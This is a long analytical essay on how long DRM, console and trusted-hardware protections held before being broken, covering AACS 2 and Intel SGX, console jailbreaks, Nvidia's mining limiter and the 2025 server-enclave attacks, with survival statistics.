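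People had earlier recorded 4K video from the cable to the screen, but that would not normally produce a disc image like this one. Display Daily's *Has UHD Blu-ray Been Cracked?* suggested that somebody might have stolen the image during production, as had happened with the series *Orange Is the New Black*. That explanation became less plausible as more full copies of discs leaked during the year.

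In October a Russian company, Arusoft, began selling DeUHD, a Windows program for copying 4K discs, for €199. Arusoft listed a few dozen films and a few models of disc drive as supported, but the program failed on all three listed films that a source tried for TorrentFreak's *‘New “DeUHD” Tool Can Rip UHD Blu-Ray Discs’*. Dozens of keys for individual discs then leaked online. By December the established copying program AnyDVD and the free program MakeMKV could both use them, according to TorrentFreak's *AnyDVD Supports UHD Blu-Ray Ripping, While Devices Patch Security Holes*.

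These were keys that a player calculates from the media key and the volume ID. Each one decrypts a single release of a film without device keys, an enclave or PowerDVD. Anyone using one still has to get the encrypted data off the disc. A compliant drive requires the player to present a certificate signed by AACS LA, checks whether AACS LA has revoked it, and encrypts the data it sends over the cable inside the PC.

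Some drives let owners avoid these checks. Hobbyists called these drives "UHD-friendly" and later learned to replace the firmware on other models. MakeMKV's developer, who posts as mike admin, wrote in *LibreDrive outside MakeMKV* that a drive altered in this way reveals the volume ID and stops encrypting its data. A source told TorrentFreak, which could not verify the claim, that drive makers had received instructions to close the holes. LG did issue new firmware for one popular model, after which users could no longer copy 4K discs with it. LG described the change as improved disc compatibility. Owners could avoid such updates, and some reinstalled older firmware.

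So the drives failed publicly well before the enclave did. The origin of the disc keys is less certain. The first copy appeared nine days after PowerDVD's announcement. Somebody may have quickly found a way into the program, or the timing may only reflect the arrival in shops of the first PC drives for 4K discs, which any method of copying would have needed. Someone who sold modified drives said in boogiewoogie16787's 2024 forum thread *AACSv2 UHD DRM finally fully cracked?* that the keys used by MakeMKV and similar programs did not come from PowerDVD. He did not say how he knew, and another user who asked where they did come from got no answer.

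Van Schaik and colleagues did find one sign that PowerDVD's keys may have been misused. They compared the revocation data on a series of 4K discs and saw that AACS LA had revoked nine small ranges of keys between two versions of the data. Three of the nine were in the part of the key tree assigned to PowerDVD. AACS LA presumably suspected that somebody had misused those keys, but the discs don't record a reason, and the revocation could have happened well after 2017.

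AACS LA's next attempt, AACS 2.1, lasted about a month. *Fury* and *The Patriot* came out with it on 22 May 2018. It used an improved form of version 1's sequence keys to trace pirated copies. *AACS versions and revisions* says that licensed players also hide their model and serial number in the picture, in a form that survives recording from the screen. By June, Arusoft had a version of DeUHD that copied the new discs, and the company said it had removed the extra data. TorrentFreak's *DeUHD Beats ‘New’ AACS 2.1 UHD Blu-ray Disc Protection* reported this claim, but nobody seems to have tested it independently.

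AACS 2 kept its device keys secret, which version 1 had not. Hobbyists published a version 1 device key about ten months after the first discs went on sale, but in 2024 users on the MakeMKV forum were still saying that for version 2 they had only keys for individual discs. SGX may be part of the reason, though the secrecy made little difference to a pirate who wanted a particular film, because the key for that disc was enough to decrypt it.

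### How researchers read an enclave's memory

Researchers had been attacking SGX almost since its release. Some of the early attacks worked only against carelessly written enclaves. For example, if an enclave reads different parts of memory depending on the bits of its key, another program on the same processor can work out the key from the resulting delays. The enclave's programmer can prevent this by writing code that reads memory in the same pattern whatever the key is.

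Foreshadow, published in August 2018, exploited the way a processor carries out instructions before it has finished checking whether they are allowed, so it worked even if the enclave's programmer had made no mistakes. The attacker, who controls the operating system, marks a page of the enclave's memory as absent and then tries to read it. The processor will reject the attempt, but for a moment it uses whatever its fastest cache holds for that address.

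The attacker's program uses the secret byte to choose one of 256 places in its own memory and reads from it before the processor cancels the calculation. The contents of the chosen place stay in the cache. The attacker then times a read from each of the 256 places, and the fast one identifies the byte. The attacker can repeat this for every byte they want. The enclave doesn't need to be running, because SGX lets the operating system move enclave pages in and out of memory, which brings their contents into the cache.

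Van Schaik and colleagues counted nine attacks or groups of attacks up to 2022 that required a fix from Intel. Several leaked data from the processor's internal buffers. Plundervolt used a software control to lower the supply voltage until the processor made calculation errors that revealed a key, and PLATYPUS recovered keys from the processor's own power readings. Eight of the nine affected Skylake, the first generation with SGX, and two affected Rocket Lake, from 2021. Intel's newer designs resisted most of the older attacks, but one of the two that affected Rocket Lake was ÆPIC Leak, an August 2022 attack that did not affect older chips and could also read enclave memory.

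### Playing a disc without SGX

PowerDVD accepted processors with the status "group out of date", so the researchers used the Foreshadow attack to extract the attestation key from an unpatched Skylake laptop processor, an i7-6820HQ.

They then replaced Intel's quoting enclave with a short Python script that used the stolen key to sign whatever they gave it. They copied CyberLink's key-fetching enclave out of SGX and ran it as an ordinary program, so they could watch everything it did. The script signed a quote stating that this program was a genuine CyberLink enclave. CyberLink's server accepted the quote and sent the device keys, along with the certificate that a player shows to a disc drive.

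With the download, the researchers could also decrypt the larger enclave and study the secret AACS 2 algorithm. Almost the same code, including the messages programmers print while testing, was in an unprotected file that came with PowerDVD. The researchers think this file was an internal version that CyberLink shipped by mistake. The licence required CyberLink to obfuscate or encrypt the code. Because the file was unprotected, anybody who looked through the program's files could have found the algorithm without attacking SGX.

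Finally, they added AACS 2 support to an open-source library used by the VLC video player. They played an unmodified 4K disc on a Linux PC without SGX, using a licensed drive.

The researchers call the AACS 2 protocol technically well designed and blame its defeat on SGX. The protocol does seem well designed, since they did not have to break any of its cryptography. But its secrecy also suffered from CyberLink's stray file, and pirates had already been copying the discs for five years. The attack showed that one neglected laptop could supply keys for every 4K disc on sale, which a leaked disc key cannot do.

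Van Schaik and colleagues recommended that CyberLink divide its customers into small groups with different keys and use the tracing features of AACS 2.1. If a copied film appeared, the licensor could then revoke one group's keys.

### Why CyberLink trusted unpatched machines

Intel fixes SGX flaws with new microcode, a layer of instructions inside the processor that the processor has to reload every time it starts. The operating system can load microcode, but SGX is designed on the assumption that an attacker may control the operating system, so the fix has to come in an update to the BIOS, the motherboard's start-up software. Each motherboard maker prepares its own updates and tests them, because a faulty one can leave a computer unable to start.

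Van Schaik and colleagues measured the delay by downloading every BIOS update they could find from six manufacturers and searching them for fixes to six SGX flaws. The median delay between the publication of a flaw and the posting of the update ranged from 25 days at HP to 125 days at Lenovo, with a median of 52 days across manufacturers. Software makers are much faster, and van Schaik and colleagues cite a study in which 78.8% of software flaws already had a fix on the day they became public.

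The *SGX.Fail* slides by Genkin and Garman give a range of 37 to 329 days for BIOS updates after SGX flaws. In the paper on the same research, those figures describe how long manufacturers took to adopt any Intel microcode, whether or not it fixed a security problem. The range for SGX fixes is shorter, but it understates the delay for users because it ends when the manufacturer posts the file and leaves out products that never got an update. Many owners never install a BIOS update, and the researchers had no way to measure how many did.

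CyberLink could have refused to send keys to out-of-date machines. But each time someone published a new attack, customers would have been unable to play discs they had bought, often for two months or more, until they installed an update that many had never heard of. Some would have been locked out permanently. Instead, CyberLink accepted unpatched machines, which were vulnerable to almost every published attack on SGX. The researchers reported the problem but still expected the company to continue accepting them, according to their website, *SGX.Fail: How Stuff Gets eXposed*.

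CyberLink's choice made commercial sense. Its customers had paid for a film player, and the losses from a leaked key would fall mainly on the studios. A stricter company would still have been vulnerable, as the researchers showed with Secret Network, a blockchain that used SGX to hide its users' transactions. Every computer in the network held the same key in an enclave. The network checked new computers for known flaws before letting them join, but Intel still rated machines vulnerable to ÆPIC Leak as trusted two months after the attack became public. The researchers bought such a machine, joined the network, and extracted a key that could decrypt every private transaction since the service began.

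Intel had planned to stop trusting those vulnerable machines in March 2023, but moved the date up to 29 November 2022 for some of them. Genkin and Garman note that Intel runs one attestation service for everybody. The blockchain needed Intel to reject vulnerable machines immediately, while a film player's customers needed months before Intel did so.

Intel can also revoke individual attestation keys that become public, but attestation gets slower as the revocation list grows. When Intel has only a signature from a compromised chip, and not its key, each entry adds about five milliseconds to the time a processor needs to sign a quote. The researchers calculated that with 720,000 entries, signing would take an hour. With cheap processors at $50 each, somebody could deliberately cause this delay for a whole group of chips for $36 million, though nobody is known to have tried.

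### What the 2023 congress talk released

Adam Batori, one of the researchers, presented the AACS 2 work in December 2023 at the Chaos Communication Congress, a hacker conference in Germany. He explained how AACS 2 derives its keys, revokes players and traces leaks, and demonstrated a 4K disc playing on an unofficial system. According to the abstract, this was the first full compromise of the scheme. The group's paper had already described the full algorithm in enough detail that a skilled programmer could probably write a player from it.

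Neither the talk nor the paper included any device keys or certificates. After the video came out in February 2024, forum users noticed that the two values it showed looked like hashes of keys. A hash would let the researchers prove they had the keys without revealing them. One user pointed out that the published algorithm can't decrypt new discs without device keys that AACS LA has not revoked. The talk therefore changed little for people who copied films, who kept using disc keys and modified drives.

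### Intel drops SGX from desktop processors

By then, most buyers of new PCs could not play 4K discs with PowerDVD. Intel had removed SGX from its Core processors starting with the 11th generation, and its support page states that 4K discs cannot play on them. It kept SGX in server processors. The GNU Project attributes the removal to SGX's long series of security flaws, but Intel's page gives no reason. PCs with AMD processors had never had SGX, so they could never play the discs with licensed software.

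Brinkmann (2022), in *Intel's dropping of SGX prevents Ultra HD Blu-Ray playback on PCs*, reported that CyberLink advised its customers to stay on 7th- to 10th-generation processors and to avoid Windows 11 and new Intel drivers, which might remove support for SGX. Researchers had already published working attacks on these ageing machines. Customers who wanted a newer PC could still buy a standalone player or a games console with a 4K disc drive. According to forum users, CyberLink removed 4K disc playback from PowerDVD in early 2024, less than seven years after introducing it.

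Lawful buyers lost more from this than pirates did. Two readers of Brinkmann's article described methods that didn't need SGX. One copied his own discs to a home server with MakeMKV and a drive running modified firmware, and the other had played discs for years on a PC with an AMD processor.

### The three dates

SGX's dates are hard to compare with a console's because SGX protects whatever software a company puts in it. The table counts Foreshadow as the first demonstration because earlier attacks depended on how the enclave's code was written. PowerDVD's own use of SGX failed publicly in late 2022, about five and a half years after CyberLink introduced it. For the discs, the table counts the first copy as the first demonstration, although its makers never published their method.

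| | SGX | 4K disc protection (AACS 2) |
|---|---|---|
| First retail sale | 2015 | early 2016 |
| First public demonstration | August 2018 (Foreshadow), about 3 years | by 4 May 2017 (copied disc), about 14 months |
| First tool others could use | by August 2022 (published code for ÆPIC Leak), about 7 years | October 2017 (DeUHD), about 19 months |
| First break the maker could not undo | none known up to 2023; physical attacks on server chips followed in 2025 | 2017, for discs whose keys leaked; none known for the system as a whole |

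## What do the records show when they are put side by side?

The original Xbox lasted 192 days before its first public break, and the Xbox One's boot ROM lasted more than twelve years. The discs, video links, processors and other consoles fall between these two. Intervals in the table below run from first retail sale, except those for the two versions of HDCP, which run from the release of the specification.

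| System | Clock starts | First demonstration | First tool | First break the maker could not undo | What failed | Could the maker repair units already sold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSS (DVD) | early 1997 | over 2½ years | over 2½ years | over 2½ years | software player, then weak cipher | No |
| HDCP 1.x | Feb 2000 | 1 y 3 m | before 10 y 7 m | 10 y 7 m | shared secret | No |
| Xbox | Nov 2001 | 6 m | by 13 m | 6 m | shared secret | No |
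| Xbox 360 | Nov 2005 | 1 y 1 m | 3 y 9 m | 5 y 9 m | code flaw, then fault injection | Only the code flaw |
| AACS 1 | Apr 2006 | 8 m | 10 m | 10 m for discs sold | software player | Players yes, discs no |
| PlayStation 3 | Nov 2006 | 3 y 2 m | 3 y 9 m | 4 y 1 m | fault injection, code flaw, signature misuse | Partly |
| Wii | Nov 2006 | 1 y 1 m | 1 y 3 m | 2 y 6 m | code flaw in the signature check | Not on about 30 million |
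| HDCP 2.x | Oct 2008 | 3 y 10 m | by 7 y | none known for 2.2 or later | protocol flaw | No, but studios could refuse old televisions |
| Xbox One (2013) | Nov 2013 | 12 y 3 m | none reported | 12 y 3 m | fault injection | No |
| SGX | 2015 | about 3 y | about 7 y | none known by 2023 | side channel | Mostly, by updates |
| AACS 2 | early 2016 | 1 y 2 m | 1 y 7 m | 2017, for discs whose keys leaked | disc drives; source of first keys unknown | Drives yes, discs no |
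| Switch | Mar 2017 | 10 m | under 14 m | 14 m | code flaw in boot ROM | No |

The last two columns simplify a good deal. The Switch appears under "code flaw", but researchers first needed a copy of the boot ROM, which the chip normally hides by setting a lock early in its start-up. *The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching* (2021), a study of Nvidia's chips, reports that several researchers independently disturbed the chip's voltage so that it skipped the locking instruction. "No" in the last column means only that the maker could not remove the weakness. *Methodically Defeating Nintendo Switch Security* (2019) is a first-hand account by hackers who thought they had finished once they could run code at boot ROM level, and were then surprised when Nintendo reworked its chain of trust.

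### Steil's table

Michael Steil of the Xbox Linux Project tried a comparison of this kind in his part of *Why Silicon-Based Security is still that hard* (Steil and Domke, 2007), a talk on the Xbox 360's defences at a hacker congress in Germany. He argued that hackers will eventually get into any locked-down system. He updated his table in *Playstation 3 Hacking* (2010), after hackers had begun to break the PlayStation 3's protection. The updated table is below, with the shortest times first. "Homebrew" means programs that hobbyists write and run without the maker's approval.

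| Device | Year | Protection, according to Steil | Time to hack | Hacked for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iPad | 2010 | signed and encrypted start-up and programs | 1 day | homebrew |
| iPhone | 2007 | signed and encrypted start-up and programs | 11 days | homebrew, SIM unlocking |
| Apple TV | 2007 | signed start-up program | 2 weeks | Linux |
| Wii | 2006 | encrypted start-up | 1 month | Linux |
| PSP | 2004 | signed start-up and programs | 2 months | homebrew |
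| dbox2 (TV receiver) | 2000 | signed kernel | 3 months | Linux |
| Xbox | 2001 | encrypted and signed start-up, signed programs | 4 months | Linux, homebrew |
| Nintendo DS | 2004 | signed and encrypted programs | 6 months | homebrew |
| GameCube | 2001 | encrypted start-up | 12 months | homebrew |
| Xbox 360 | 2005 | as the Xbox, plus encrypted memory, hypervisor, fuses | 12 months | Linux, homebrew |
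| PlayStation 3 | 2006 | as the Xbox, plus hypervisor, fuses, isolated processor | 4 years | piracy, homebrew |
| iPod | 2001 | checksum | under 12 months | Linux |
| PlayStation 2 | 1999 | unknown | unknown | piracy |

The figures are rough. The 2007 version lists the iPhone as lasting a month, but the 2010 version lists it as lasting 11 days. The post says the PlayStation 3 was hacked "about three and a half years" after launch, which the table rounds up to four.

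Eleven lifetimes remain after excluding the PlayStation 2, which has no date, and the iPod, which has only an upper limit. Their median is 3 months. Including the iPod would put the median between 2.5 and 3.5 months, whatever the iPod's true figure. The mean is about 8 months, because the PlayStation 3 alone accounts for more than half of the total.

Adding the Switch at 14 months and the Xbox One at 147 raises the mean lifetime from 8 to 19 months and the longest from four years to twelve. The median barely changes, and for the thirteen devices it is 4 months. Both new consoles are in the upper half of the list, and how long they lasted beyond the median doesn't affect it.

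The definition of a break matters much more. Steil gives the Wii one month, probably counting the disc-drive chips, while the first table gives it 13 months. For the six consoles in that table, the median time is 13 months to a first demonstration, about 30 months to a first tool, and a little over three years to a break the maker could not undo. Estimates of "three months" and "three years" may therefore both be calculated correctly.

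### Does better security last longer?

Steil saw a "pretty clear correlation" between the quality of a device's security and the time it took to hack, with two exceptions. The GameCube had weak protection but still lasted a year. He thought this was because hackers worked first on the more powerful Xbox, which came out at the same time. He attributed the PlayStation 3's long survival to hackers' lack of motive.

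The correlation is weaker than he suggests. Four of the devices (Apple TV, Wii, dbox2 and GameCube) protected only the start-up stage or the kernel, and their median lifetime was 2 months. Five others (iPad, iPhone, PSP, Xbox and DS) signed the programs that owners run, usually along with the start-up code, and their median was also 2 months. The correlation therefore depends entirely on two devices with much more elaborate defences, the Xbox 360, which lasted 12 months, and the PlayStation 3, which lasted four years. If the PlayStation 3 is an exception, only the Xbox 360 supports the correlation.

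A list of security features also doesn't show how well the maker built them. bushing and colleagues compared the Xbox, Wii, Xbox 360 and PlayStation 3 on fourteen features, such as encrypted memory and separate keys for each console. The PlayStation 3 had many of these and a standard signature method, but Sony made the signatures insecure by reusing a number that should have been random.

The Xbox 360's hypervisor supports Steil's argument better than his table does. icode4.coffee's *Hacking the Xbox 360 Hypervisor Part 2*, by a researcher who eventually broke the hypervisor in software, calls it one of the most secure pieces of code Microsoft has written. According to the post, only one software bug had been found in it before then, and the researcher had spent a lot of time looking for others without finding anything significant. Hackers badly wanted to open the console, and in 2011 they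 did so by sending pulses to the processor, without attacking the hypervisor's code. The careful code seems to have withstood heavy attack for much longer than the console did.

### Does allowing Linux keep attackers away?

Steil's second claim was that the hackers in his table wanted to run Linux or homebrew, and that piracy followed as a side effect. His main evidence was the PlayStation 3. Sony had allowed Linux on it and sponsored the adaptation, so the people who normally broke consoles had little reason to break this one. The breaks came in 2010, after Sony had left the Linux option out of the slim model in September 2009. Steil wrote that if Sony had kept Linux, the PlayStation 3 would have been the first system that nobody ever hacked.

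bushing and colleagues agreed, which is why they counted 12 months from the slim model's release where Steil has four years. With this change, no device in his table lasted more than a year, and the median is still 3 months.

Restarting the clock when the slim model appeared seems too generous to the theory, because hackers had already had three years to study the machine, and Hotz ran his attack from inside Linux on an older console. Official Linux probably reduced the wish to attack the PlayStation 3, but it also gave attackers a place to work from.

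Another reader objected in the comments that Steil was counting unlike things together. On the first Xbox the whole chain of trust had collapsed, whereas the holes in the Xbox 360 and (so far) the PlayStation 3 were kernel exploits that the maker could fix. The objection is good, and it changes the result. Measured to the first break that the maker could not undo, the PlayStation 3 lasted 4 years 1 month and the Xbox 360 lasted 5 years 9 months. The Xbox 360, on which Microsoft never offered Linux, therefore outlasted the PlayStation 3, which was supposed to be the exception.

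Other readers thought the talk of Linux was a cover for piracy. One wrote that sellers of $150 modchips did not expect to make their money from hobbyists. The same reader admitted writing a hack for piracy and adding features against pirate use purely as protection. Several pointed out that Steil had left out the first working hack of the Xbox 360, which changed the disc drive so that it would play copied games. A commenter the others called Felix, presumably Domke, replied that the drive hack was separate and perhaps deserved its own row. He said that hackers with a commercial or piracy background had rarely produced the interesting breaks, and that companies usually got involved after someone else had shown how to do it.

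PSJailbreak had already given pirates what they wanted, but people were still working on the PlayStation 3 to get Linux back. He also predicted that they would dismantle all of its security in the process, including the isolated part of the processor. At the end of December fail0verflow announced that it had done roughly that, which suggests he understood these hackers' motives.

Steil's version is too strong, since his own table gives piracy as the reason for hacking the PlayStation 2. A weaker version, that people who wanted to use what they owned often made the first break, also fits the disc cases. Johansen and muslix64 both said they wanted to play discs on their own computers, and SlySoft later sold copying software to everyone else. But the trade in copies could start without such people, as the Xbox 360's disc drive shows.

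### Whether the Xbox One fits

Microsoft also let Xbox One owners install their own apps, including emulators of older consoles. SiliconANGLE's *Xbox Dev Mode turns your retail Xbox One into a dev kit* (2016) reported the launch of this feature, Developer Mode, on 30 March 2016. Microsoft's *Xbox Developer Mode activation* explains that a console in this mode can't play retail games, so the mode was of no use to pirates.

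After the Bliss attack, several writers gave this as the reason nobody had broken the console earlier. Kotaku's *The 'Unhackable' Xbox One Has Finally Been Hacked, 12 Years After Release* (2026) repeated the argument from the YouTube channel Modern Vintage Gamer, and Windows Central's *The original Xbox One has reportedly been jailbroken* (2026) reported that parts of the community had considered hacking it unnecessary.

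The Xbox One had been on sale for 28 months before Developer Mode arrived, and nobody had publicly broken it. Hackers had demonstrated breaks of the first Xbox, the Wii and the Xbox 360 by that age. Developer Mode may explain some of the ten years that followed, but it cannot explain the first 28 months.

There are also rival explanations for how long the Xbox One's protection lasted. *The 'Unhackable' Xbox One Finally Got Hacked* (2026), a post on a personal blog, says that nearly all of the console's games were also on PCs, where pirates could get them more easily. Kotaku says that the PlayStation 4, which hackers had jailbroken by 2016, outsold the Xbox One by two to one, so it had more owners who might want to break it. Microsoft had also built the Xbox One to withstand physical attack. All three factors would make the protection last longer, but a single console cannot show how much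 each contributed.

The 2024 attack on the app system supports Steil a little. One of its developers said it was not a jailbreak, according to Wccftech's *Xbox Series X New Kernel Exploit Collateral Damage Released Online*. It gave control of the same environment that Developer Mode already opens, and it did not permit piracy. So the easiest target left on the console offered hackers almost nothing new. Xbox One Research's *A few things have happened since the last news recap* (2024) adds that Microsoft removed the app behind the attack from the store.

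Gaasedelen may have attacked the boot ROM for the challenge, a motive that Steil's table has no column for. According to the abstract of his talk, published by RE//verse, "unhackable" had begun to sound like a challenge. A free outlet for hobbyists does not discourage someone motivated by the difficulty.

### Keeping the unbroken devices in

All of the medians so far leave out the censored records, the devices that nobody has broken. Dropping them makes protection look shorter-lived than it is. Suppose a maker sells ten models, hackers break five within a year, and the other five are still intact after ten years. The median time to a break among the broken models is under a year, though half of all the models have lasted at least ten years.

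Treating an unbroken device as if it broke today is also wrong, because it may have years left. The statisticians Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published the usual method for handling this in 1958. For each break, in order of age, the method takes the devices that had reached that age unbroken and calculates the share that survived past it. It then multiplies these shares together. A censored device counts as a survivor up to its present age and is then dropped from the calculation.

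This section applies the method to eight consoles, as of October 2026: the six in the first table, the PlayStation 5, and the Xbox Series X and S, counted as one because they share a design. A console counts as broken when somebody publishes a break that the maker cannot undo on units already sold.

| Months on sale | What happened | Consoles in the calculation | Estimated share unbroken |
|---|---|---|---|
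| 6 | Xbox broken | 8 | 88% |
| 14 | Switch broken | 7 | 75% |
| 30 | Wii broken | 6 | 63% |
| 49 | PlayStation 3 broken | 5 | 50% |
| 69 | Xbox 360 broken | 4 | 38% |
| 71 | Xbox Series and PlayStation 5 leave, unbroken | 3 | 38% |
| 147 | Xbox One broken | 1 | 0% |

The curve reaches one half at 49 months, so the median is about four years. Ignoring the two unbroken consoles would have given a median of a little over three years. The PlayStation 5 is a debatable entry because attacks on particular versions of its software exist, but the median is the same without it.

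The curve falls to zero at the end because the Xbox One was the only console left in the calculation at that age, and it then broke. Beyond about six years, the curve contains almost no information about consoles in general. It is imprecise before then too. If the eight consoles are treated as a random sample, which they are not, the 95% range for the share still unbroken after 49 months runs from about 16% to 84%.

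Counting hardware revisions separately would also change the median, which would fall between about two and a half years and nearly six, depending on which revisions one includes. The Xbox One S has lasted about ten years and the One X about nine without a public break of the part that runs games, while the corrected Switch lasted about two years and the revised original Xbox two weeks.

The method also assumes that the unbroken devices would be broken at the same rate as the others. That is doubtful here, because the unbroken consoles are the newest, and their designers had studied how the older ones were broken.

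### Devices and breaks that the records miss

People compile lists of hacks, so a device usually appears on one only after it has been hacked. Steil concluded that no popular locked-down system had ever escaped being hacked, but the word "popular" leaves out products that hardly anyone attacked. The IBM 4758, whose hardware Anderson's group never got through, would have a very good record in a list like Steil's, but nobody lists bank processors with consoles.

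Steil's table leaves out one of the worst results as well as some of the best. A reader asked why Sega's Dreamcast was missing, since owners could play copied games on an unmodified console. Another replied that it was probably missing because nobody had needed to hack it.

His blank entry for the PlayStation 2 may hide another long lifetime. According to *Tamper Resistance*, Sony gave the console a system called MagicGate to check that accessories such as memory cards were genuine, and rival accessory makers needed several years and millions of dollars to catch up. MagicGate protected sales of memory cards, not games, so counting it would add one more kind of protection to the comparison.

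Because hackers can keep a break secret, the real failure may have come earlier than the public one, but not later. Hackers can also keep quiet about how they made a break. The people who say they calculated HDCP's master key waited fourteen years to explain how. In what looks like a private joke about it, bushing and colleagues boast in their December 2010 slides of a "full reconstruction of the $REDACTED", which had reached the press that year and completely broken something else whose name they also blacked out. If that was HDCP, as seems likely, the slides support the later account and show that hackers can withhold the story of a break for years even when they are eager to tell it.

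In these records, time to compromise runs from first sale, whether or not anyone is trying to break the protection. *Tamper Resistance* gives the clearest case. Phone SIM cards from the late 1980s had little protection, but they faced no capable opponents, because someone who hacked his own SIM could only charge calls to his own account. The makers' customers would not pay for serious security until about 1995. Satellite television changed this. In 1993 British satellite broadcasts of *Star Trek* became encrypted, and viewers in Germany could not buy them legally at any price. Many keen students then began looking for weaknesses in the cards. A time to compromise measured from the first smartcard would mostly have counted years when people had little reason to attack the cards.

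The iPad's protection lasted one day, but the iPad ran much the same software as the iPhone, which hackers had already been studying for three years. The one-day figure is therefore a poor estimate of how long the protection would have taken to break from scratch.

Finally, the records come from different periods, and attack and defence have not improved at the same pace. In Anderson's rough history of smartcards, everything got broken in the late 1990s. By the late 2000s, when the second edition of his book came out, an attacker could expect to need a year and over a million dollars, with no certainty of success. By 2019 he thought attackers were starting to catch up. Security chips had mostly stopped shrinking at around 100 nanometres, while makers of test equipment were preparing for 9 nanometres. Chinese firms would reverse-engineer a chip for 30 cents a logic gate, or about $30,000 for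 a typical smartcard. A median over thirty years combines these periods, but a chip that goes on sale now will face the attackers of the 2030s.

### Patterns that survive

After these corrections, the records show no typical lifetime. The median varies with what one counts, from 3 months to nearly 6 years, and each figure depends on a handful of products.

The order of events within each product is more reliable, because a wrong launch date or an unrepresentative list would not change it. On the Switch, the PlayStation 3, the Wii and the Xbox 360, the permanent break came 4, 11, 17 and 56 months, respectively, after an earlier public one. The makers issued fixes in the meantime, and most of them worked on the consoles that received them, but then somebody reached a part that no update could change. On the original Xbox, the first break was permanent, because every console held the same secret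 and relied on start-up code in the chip that Microsoft could not alter.

The link between shared secrets and lasting damage holds up for the same reason. When attackers obtained a secret that a whole product family depended on, as with HDCP 1 and the first Xbox, the maker could not repair the units already sold, whether the secret had lasted six months or ten years. AACS could at least block a leaked key from playing new discs. Undisclosed breaks can change the date of such a failure, but not whether the maker could repair it.

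Steil was probably right that hackers' attention affects how long protection lasts, but the PlayStation 3 and the Xbox One are weak evidence for it. Both gave hobbyists an official way to run their own software and also had unusually strong engineering, so we can't tell which kept attackers out. The GameCube and the early SIM cards are better evidence, because their protection was weak and still lasted while hackers were busy elsewhere or had nothing to gain. A long record is therefore weak evidence of good engineering unless someone capable was trying to break the protection throughout.

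Good engineering also helps protection last, at least in the few cases where attackers kept trying. The Xbox 360's hypervisor resisted software attacks for years after Microsoft fixed its first bug, and the Xbox One's boot ROM was broken only with two precisely timed faults. Where the code was good, attackers interfered with the power supply and the reset line instead. Similarly, after Nvidia corrected the code in the Switch's boot ROM, the modchip that defeated the new consoles used fault injection.

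## Have limits on graphics cards and server processors held up against their owners?

In 2021 Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that companies use for AI, sold graphics cards that it had deliberately limited to half speed for one kind of computation. Owners had full speed back after 14 months. In 2025 academic researchers used equipment they priced at under $1,000 to break the enclaves of current Intel and AMD server processors, the kind that control AI accelerators in data centres.

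### Nvidia's limit on mining

In early 2021, the cryptocurrency Ethereum paid people, known as miners, to run a repetitive calculation on their computers. Gaming cards did this well, and miners bought so many that gamers struggled to find one. Nvidia responded by putting a limiter on the GeForce RTX 3060, which went on sale for $329 on 25 February. The card ran games at full speed but mined Ethereum at about half the rate it could have reached without the limiter. AnandTech's *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* described the limiter as essentially a DRM system. Nvidia later labelled such cards Lite Hash Rate (LHR), the hash rate being the number of attempts at the mining calculation that a card makes each second. Nvidia also sold separate cards for miners, so it had a commercial reason to keep the two markets separate.

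Nvidia said that owners would not be able to remove the RTX 3060's mining limiter because the driver, the chip and the card's firmware carried out a secure handshake. According to XDA Developers' *Ethereum mining restrictions on NVIDIA GeForce RTX 3060 unlocked*, the company also said that going back to an older driver would not help. The limiter failed because of a newer driver. Tyson (2021), in *Nvidia GeForce 470.05 driver kills RTX 3060 hash rate limiter*, reported that the card was unlocked on 15 March 2021, 18 days after its launch. Nvidia told TechRadar, in *Did Nvidia just unlock RTX 3060 cryptomining by mistake?*, that the driver "inadvertently included code used for internal development", which removed the limiter in some configurations. Legit Reviews' *Mistake Enables Full GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining* confirmed a rate of over 50 million hashes per second and said that Microsoft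 had distributed the driver to people testing early versions of Windows 10.

The handshake probably worked as Nvidia intended, because the driver was a genuine Nvidia product. Such a check can verify who made a program, but not whether they meant to release it.

Nvidia withdrew the driver, but people who had downloaded it could keep it. In May 2021 the company began shipping RTX 3060 cards with a revised limiter, and extended the restriction to new RTX 3060 Ti, 3070 and 3080 cards. In August 2021, five months after the leaked driver, a version of the mining program NBMiner brought restricted cards to about 70% of full speed, raising their output by roughly 40%. In February 2022 a criminal group called Lapsus$ stole internal files from Nvidia, demanded that it remove the limiter, and offered to sell a bypass. On 7 May 2022 NiceHash, a marketplace for mining power, released software that restored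 full speed. Nobody has shown that this software drew on the stolen files.

Owners could also get around the limiter by mining a currency other than Ethereum. The limiter had to detect Ethereum mining and leave other work alone so that games would not suffer. Tyson notes that some early claims of a hack turned out to involve miners who were collecting Ravencoin instead.

Ethereum stopped using mining in September 2022, about 19 months after the RTX 3060 went on sale. The limiter therefore kept at least some of its effect for about three-quarters of the time it mattered, although miners had a direct financial reason to remove it. It held up better than the 18-day figure suggests, but still poorly for anyone who needs a complete limit, since restricted cards were running at 70% of full speed within six months.

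### Physical attacks on server enclaves

Intel kept SGX on its Xeon server chips and added TDX, which protects a whole virtual machine, the simulated computer that a cloud customer rents. AMD's equivalent of TDX is SEV-SNP. Both encrypt the virtual machine's memory and produce an attestation, so the customer doesn't have to trust the cloud company's software or staff.

In autumn 2025, researchers disclosed the WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail attacks on these systems. Each requires opening the server and attaching a device to its memory. Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) lists the affected processor generations. The times below for WireTap and TEE.fail come from *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post by someone at Ritual, a company building a blockchain on enclaves.

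| Attack | Made public | What it broke | Claimed equipment cost | Time to get the keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | 30 September 2025 | SGX on 3rd-generation Xeon | under $1,000 | under 45 minutes |
| Battering RAM | autumn 2025 | SGX on 3rd-generation Xeon, and SEV-SNP on older AMD servers | about $50 | not stated |
| TEE.fail | 28 October 2025 | SGX and TDX on 4th- and 5th-generation Xeon and Xeon 6; SEV-SNP on AMD's Zen 5 | under $1,000 | about 15 minutes |

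The times presumably assume a finished set-up and somebody who knows how to use it. The costs leave out the researchers' work, which took far longer than 15 minutes. But the equipment is much cheaper than people had thought. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) note in *TEE.fail*, a conference poster on their attack, that earlier research had put the cost of tapping a server's memory at around $170,000. They argue that a hobbyist could do it with second-hand parts.

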